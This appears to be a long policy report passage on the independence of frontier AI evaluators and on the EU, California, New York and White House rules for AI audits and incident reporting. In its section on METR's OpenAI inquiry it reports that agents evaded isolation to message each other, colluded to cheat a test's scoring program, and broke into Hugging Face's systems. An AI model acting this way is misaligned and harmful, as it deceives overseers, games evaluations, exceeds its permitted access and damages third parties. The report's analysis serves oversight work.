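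4. Protection from retaliation. A company should not sue evaluators over an unflattering conclusion, and evaluators need funding that will survive one.
5. Access. Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, and talk to staff one to one.

Some of the signatories lead organisations that want to be given access, so they stand to benefit from the fifth condition. But the first condition would cost them revenue, because it would stop them from selling much else to the companies they evaluate.

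### Gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 makes evaluators look independent when they are not. His simplest criticism is that the checklist covers only jobs that staff hold at the company during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month, has just finished consulting for the company, or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals also ask about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

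He found cases of each kind. One evaluator in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A contributor to METR's May report had recently worked for OpenAI, which the report covered. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI.

METR evidently disclosed the job talks itself, since Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures as his source. A conscientious evaluator could also read section 2.4's general duty to disclose conflicts as covering a job offer. But a checklist is meant to catch what people overlook or would rather not mention, and adding a question about the past four years to this one would take a single line.

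Another gap is that Section 2.2 rules out control by the company under test but not by its rivals, who might gain from a harsh report. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing product join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. AEF-1 only asks for disclosure of a rival's stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and began working inside OpenAI in November 2026. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

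He also objects that the forum's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 is lenient about family and friends. In his invented example, a man gives his sister his shares in an AI company, then founds an evaluation group with money from the charity of their father, who has also invested in the company. The man then evaluates the company while his sister offers him a job there. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

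Better questions could close all these gaps, but they couldn't resolve Bak-Coleman's last criticism. The man in the example also worries that the company won't invite him back if his evaluation isn't glowing. Every evaluator who relies on voluntary access is in this position, so disclosing it wouldn't help readers decide which reports to trust less. The remedy would have to change who decides whether evaluators are invited back.

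The forum has argued its side only briefly. After Bak-Coleman's first article, in late November, some people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded in an article on 3 December.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

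*Audit Cards* (2025), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, offers a convenient way to set out such terms. An audit card describes six features of an audit and states its justification, assumptions and limitations. A card for this inquiry might read as follows.

| Feature | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free model credits. |
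| Scope | Seven agreed questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. |
| Methods | Experiments, reading, and analysis by AI agents of more material than three people could read. |
| Access | Six days on site, talks with staff, more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The researchers could not query the main model involved. |
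| Integrity of the process | METR could publish the general scope and terms. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. |
| Review | OpenAI received earlier versions of the report and commented on the last one. |

The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited the researchers back for two more days after they questioned how it had put the data together, and for another two after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. They didn't learn until the third visit that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a stage in a project, was an agent's name. A report written after the first two days would have contained that mistake and been based on fewer transcripts. The extra visits reflect well on OpenAI, but the researchers depended on OpenAI to allow them.

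The inquiry established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents worked together on ways to cheat the program that scored the test, and this led to the attack, apparently to learn how the program worked. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

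METR describes weaknesses in the evidence. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data, the AI agents that did much of the analysis were often unreliable, and some of the transcripts were unreliable too.

The questions outside the inquiry's scope matter at least as much as those within it to anyone who wants to know whether the incident could happen again. The exclusions listed in Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident before it was published and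 had no mandate to check it.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

METR has a fair case for calling the investigation independent. Its researchers had no fee at stake, they published their terms, and their findings embarrassed OpenAI. They marked redactions and stated that, apart from those, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. For example, OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while their private report had over 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

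The best evidence on the other side comes from METR, which explains in a footnote to its report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

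Here the evaluator admits to having felt the pressure from future access that Bak-Coleman describes. Bak-Coleman calls such arrangements "clearly captured evaluations". Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) criticize the inquiry more mildly in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They consider it valuable but point to its narrow scope, small staff and limited access.

The disagreement is partly about what "independent" means. METR seems to have been financially independent and free to reach its own conclusions, but it did not choose the subject and only partly controlled what it published. By the standards of the forum's letter, which appeared three weeks later, the inquiry would do well on payment and badly on access, and OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information was much broader than the letter's standards would allow. Readers can reasonably believe the report's findings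 about the agents, but the report is not a verdict on OpenAI's safety practices, which OpenAI's terms excluded from the inquiry.

### The OpenAI pilots of November 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised evaluators at OpenAI employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

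| Evaluator | Size or length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, in training, in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect this from their reasoning | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
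| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, then the systems that monitor its models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run. |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging training runs by looking inside the model | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public along the way |

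These terms are better than those of the August inquiry in several ways. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists Transluce's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If they disagree, Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the full, unredacted report.

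Two of Transluce's other terms give OpenAI more power. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, officially to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce also may not publish results about internal models, the kind that did most of the damage in July. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its testers, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

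OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a former evaluator can't take certain jobs. Charnock and colleagues recommend a period that keeps evaluators from joining a rival, to protect the evaluated company's secrets. A cooling-off period can also protect readers of the evaluation by keeping evaluators from joining the company they have just evaluated, as it does for financial auditors.

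#### The promise of employee-level access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism of the whole programme. Von Arx objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

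Under Apollo's rules, for example, its evaluators can talk to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This would probably deter an engineer who was worried about a safety problem but afraid to say so. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to do so, Apollo can report that it declined.

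OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that the pilots may satisfy the companies' accord with the White House but that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He approves of the choice of evaluators but has a reservation about Goodfire, whose project looks to him like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's reported interest and Anthropic's investment make Goodfire a poor fit for the forum's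 first condition.

The critics are right about the pledge, but a narrow study on published terms can still be useful, and it's easier to judge than a broad one on secret terms. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the limits were temporary.

### METR's work at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment at a leading AI company, and it uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

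In a larger project from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project involved the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it again accepted free use of the company's models.

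METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One benchmark index showed a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of it. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

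That table is better than silent redaction because it shows readers where the argument depends on METR's word. But METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts, who won't be able to see it, might have interpreted it differently.

The arrangement still left METR free to disagree with Anthropic. Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had read the private version of the risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

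Redaction has been contentious at both companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The evidence a company wants to keep from competitors may also show how dangerous its models are, so even an honest redaction can remove what readers most need.

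Charnock and colleagues suggest terms that would protect secrets and still limit the company's discretion. Evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would have to give a reason each time it refused access. It could redact sensitive information under a narrow definition, but the evaluators would have the final say over the text and would state which redactions affected the conclusions. Serious problems that stayed unresolved would go to the board and eventually to a government body.

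On-site inspection is routine in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors have legal authority. A meat inspector, for example, can condemn a carcass without worrying that the slaughterhouse will ask for a different inspector next time.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Good terms for auditors achieve little if nobody acts on their reports. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that anyone had. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

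Of these, 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might matter for safety under the companies' own published frameworks. The researchers judged 179 of them to be significant risks. They then searched for a public response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if it was specific and in proportion to the problem, and if the company explicitly credited the finding.

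They found no such response for 154 of the 179. They found some sign that governments or legislatures had used 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The figure of 154 is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company may fix a problem without crediting whoever found it, or keep quiet about the fix to avoid helping attackers. The vulnerabilities that METR found at Anthropic in March are the kind that a company might well fix in private. The study therefore shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether companies ignore their findings, not that companies do ignore them. A company could easily change that by responding publicly to each finding.

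Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They want similar formal procedures in AI that require a company to respond to a finding, fix the problem, and let someone verify the repair. Charnock and colleagues propose a voluntary version, in which the company publishes a list of the recommendations it will adopt and reports on its progress.

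### Who should choose and pay

Several proposals would take the choice of auditor away from the company. The most detailed is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, which the Federation of American Scientists published in September 2026. They want the US government to create a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Private firms would still do the auditing, partly because Garcia and Siegel Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less able to act as neutral experts.

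When a clearinghouse assigns the auditors, a company can't decide which of them gets future access. Suppose the clearinghouse picks at random from eight accredited auditors. Each has a one-in-eight chance of getting a company's next audit, whether its last report on that company was favorable or critical. The company can't reward a friendly auditor with more work, and because the fees go into a common fund, it can't punish a hostile one by withholding payment.

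Random assignment wouldn't prevent every kind of influence. The company could still offer an auditor's staff jobs, and the clearinghouse would need its own rules on scope and redaction. Few organisations have the skills to audit the most capable models, so there might not be eight to choose from, and the best one for a particular question might not be selected. The fees are opt-in, so a company that preferred to choose its own evaluators could presumably stay out.

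*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating those who pay from those who evaluate as central to financial independence, and considers how to collect and distribute the money. A plan in Tech Policy Press takes as its model Germany's TÜV organisations, which began by inspecting steam boilers. The plan calls for governments to set up trusted inspectors for AI before a disaster forces them to.

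The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Accreditation increases this risk because an official seal would persuade many people who never read the audit report. If a clearinghouse accredited auditors to check only what companies were willing to show, a company could keep its riskiest models out of the audit and still display the seal.

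## What laws and public commitments require

OpenAI and Anthropic invited the outside researchers who worked inside the companies. A law can compel a company to disclose information and can penalise false statements. But the laws written for language models are new, and their strictest requirements concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. None of them would force the invented developer to tell the public that 31 of its 500 test questions were in its training data. Ordinary consumer law forbids misleading advertising, so a regulator could act against a false score of 86.0%, but someone would first have to discover that it was false.

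### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. For models released since 2 August 2025, the company must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request;
- give the businesses that build products on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
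- publish a summary of the training data.

Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories fill in a standard form before releasing a model, covering its design, training methods, data, energy use and computing power. They must keep the form for at least ten years, and businesses that build on the model can normally get the information they need from it within 14 days of asking. The Code encourages companies to publish the form but doesn't require it.

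The public gets the summary of training data, which follows a template from the AI Office. A company must describe its main types of data and name the websites it took the most text from, but it can give the amount of text as a broad range. The invented developer's nine trillion tokens would fall between "1 billion" and "10 trillion", as would a dataset a thousand times smaller. The list of websites might show that the developer copied a site that hosts the benchmark, but not whether it then removed the questions. The AI Office checks that a company has published a proper summary, but under the Act it isn't expected to compare the summary with the training data work by work.

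#### Duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations used in training is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. For Ai2's Olmo 3 32B, that is 6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^24, roughly a ninth of the threshold. The invented developer's model, trained on nine trillion tokens, would cross the threshold at about 185 billion parameters.

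Developers of models above the threshold have to assess and reduce the risks. Under the Code, they write a safety framework and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They also submit a report on each model before release, covering its risks, safeguards and outside evaluations. They must report serious incidents quickly, within two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure and within five for serious cybersecurity breaches. The public gets only summaries of the framework and model report, and only where publishing them is necessary to reduce risk.

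The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test these models before release, with two main exceptions. A company can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can do the work.

After release, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is available to them. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and handle their findings responsibly. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it applies only to companies that have signed this part of the Code. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

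#### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents from a company. If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the company to provide access to the model through its online interface or to the source code. It can order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access.

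These powers give the Commission access that no outside researcher has a right to, but they don't settle what counts as "appropriate" access for evaluators under the Code.

The AI Office has also started to define who counts as an independent evaluator. At a workshop in July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report, says evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, which are probably the hardest to write. The October report gives only the AI Office's current views, so evaluators don't yet have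 a settled standard.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. With nine trillion tokens, the invented developer would need a model of nearly 1.9 trillion parameters to reach it, though computing power used in post-training also counts. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

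- publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

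Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the gaps as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

The law doesn't require an independent auditor to check any of this. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and a negligible share for the biggest.

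#### Which incidents count

SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

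A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

This definition leaves out a lot. If a thief copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to tell the state. It is less clear whether the definition covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR's account of the attack by OpenAI's agents mentions no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. The state could perhaps treat the attack as deception, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat a test's scoring program and that this didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's Code sets a lower threshold, since a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

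An early-warning system ought to collect near misses, but SB 53's narrow definition mostly covers incidents in which someone has already been hurt. The definition is narrow because models misbehave in small ways all the time, and an office that received thousands of reports might miss the important ones.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

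New York's attorney general will be able to sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has shorter deadlines and higher penalties than California, but still relies largely on what companies tell it.

### Employees who report false claims

Since outsiders can't see most of the evidence, an employee may be the only person able to expose a false claim. SB 53 protects certain employees who report that their company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

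SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer knows that it tried 200 checkpoints, not the 12 it admits to. SB 53 wouldn't protect the engineer, who doesn't have that kind of job, and the developer's claim is about reasoning rather than catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might, if the engineer reasonably believed that the false score broke consumer law. An engineer who believed only that the score was misleading would take a bigger risk by reporting it.

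EU protection is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. The AI Office also has an anonymous reporting tool. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco, where many of the relevant people work.

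### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on a public promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it says companies should have:

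1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

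This structure is sensible and resembles the one large companies use for their accounts, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The six companies already had several of the practices in place (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

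The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the task force that oversees it agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls |
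| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, their reports go to the board committee, so the public may never see them. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

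A broken promise could still have legal consequences. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception. The company would therefore take less legal risk by saying nothing than by making a precise claim.

#### Who counts as independent

The biggest gap is in the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge them. A thorough audit and an almost worthless one could both satisfy the promise.

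Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and so would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the objection is right. Another auditor makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. A company that only wants to meet the deadline has an incentive to pick the cheapest and least demanding auditor.

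The accord could narrow this gap fairly easily by adopting either AEF-1, which is the evaluators' own standard, or the scoring system that the AI Office is developing. Both are imperfect, but each would at least exclude an auditor whom the company controls.

### The unpublished review framework

The government has a separate process for examining new models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework defining which models qualify for review. Companies that take part can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order states that this is not a licensing requirement.

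In August the White House said it would not publish the framework. Only companies that might take part would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The accord is public, but it contains no standard precise enough to test a company against.

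On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the other groups accept that the government may need to keep some parts secret for national security, but they want it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argue that Congress can't sensibly write a law on the subject without seeing how the existing process works. They also think that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

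Their request seems reasonable. Publishing the exact questions in a biological weapons test could help an attacker or let a company train on them. Publishing the rule for which models qualify, or what happens when one does badly, would carry much less risk. Without knowing such rules, customers would learn almost nothing from a statement that the government had reviewed a model.

Companies may also not feel free to decline a voluntary review if they know the government could take their models off the market. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively did this to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before release.

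The task force is also building a system for companies to report incidents. After its first formal meeting in October, it warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### Proposals for verification organisations

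Some policymakers want to turn outside assessment into a formal system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys ideas from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. One of the best-known ideas is the independent verification organisation. In the usual design, a government decides which risks developers must control and licenses private bodies to check that they do. These bodies write the detailed tests, examine developers and can withdraw their approval. The government can revoke the licence of a body that does this badly.

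A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to take part. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, offered approved developers a defence against some lawsuits. This is a strong incentive, but it could leave the public worse off if the checks were weak, because people harmed by an approved model would find it harder to win compensation. If developers could choose their verifier, verifiers might also compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

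Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel firms, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An AI body without compulsory membership and a supervisor would be much weaker than FINRA.

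A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would instead have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for the largest models. A developer that released one of these models without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire.

### What reaches the public

A regulator can receive a great deal of evidence without the public learning anything from it.

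| Regime | Public | Government only | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Summary of training data; some safety summaries | Technical documentation, full safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
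| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | The accord and promised roadmaps | Not specified | None in the accord |
| Federal review framework | Nothing about its standards | Early access to models | Unknown |

Companies will probably admit more in confidential reports to a regulator than in reports their competitors can read, and the regulator can compare reports from several companies. California plans to publish an annual summary of incidents from 2027, with the details removed. But outsiders still have to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them, much as they have to trust an auditor whose evidence is secret.

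### Compliance so far

There is little evidence so far because most of these rules are new. The EU's duty to publish a summary of training data had applied for four months when the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, and eight of its 13 companies still scored zero for disclosing basic properties of their data. This suggests that the duty hadn't yet produced much openness, but it doesn't prove that the companies broke the law. Older models have until 2027 to comply, and a summary that satisfies the EU's template could still be too vague to earn a point.

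Developers have published frameworks under SB 53, including one from Anthropic in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

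In the dispute, outsiders could compare the company's conduct with its published framework, which is more than they can do under the accord. But the company had written the framework itself, and an ambiguous sentence in it gave the company a defence. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but does not specify how demanding those frameworks must be, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less.

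### The case against heavier duties

Critics of regulation say that it costs small developers too much. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is 6 to 12% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million a year, but at most 0.12% for one that earns $500 million. The usual reply is that the law should exempt small companies, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely do. The EU exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation duties. Desai favours more assessment but warns that small developers will stay out of any system they can't afford, and wants the requirements to match the risk.

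Exempting models trained with less than a set amount of computing power also exempts the dangerous ones among them, and there will be more of these as training becomes more efficient.

Another complaint is that companies have to satisfy too many different laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes state laws as creating an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The complaint is partly justified, because a company that finds a serious problem may face different reporting deadlines in the EU, California and New York. But New York rewrote its law to match California's, so much of the same paperwork should satisfy both. A single federal law could remove the remaining differences between states without lowering the standard.

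Critics also argue that new duties would mainly produce paperwork. This is their best argument against the current laws, since neither California nor New York requires anyone independent to compare a company's reports with its records. It is weaker against laws that include inspection. Voluntary promises also produce paperwork, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring them. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) welcomed the federal review process but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

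The worry that laws will entrench large companies is harder to dismiss. These companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and if they help to write the tests, the tests may suit their own models. But large companies can gain such advantages without any law. Under the present federal arrangements, six of them agreed on the deadlines with the government, and the review framework is available only to developers that might take part. Public rules with a high threshold would make it easier for a small competitor to know what it will have to do as it grows.
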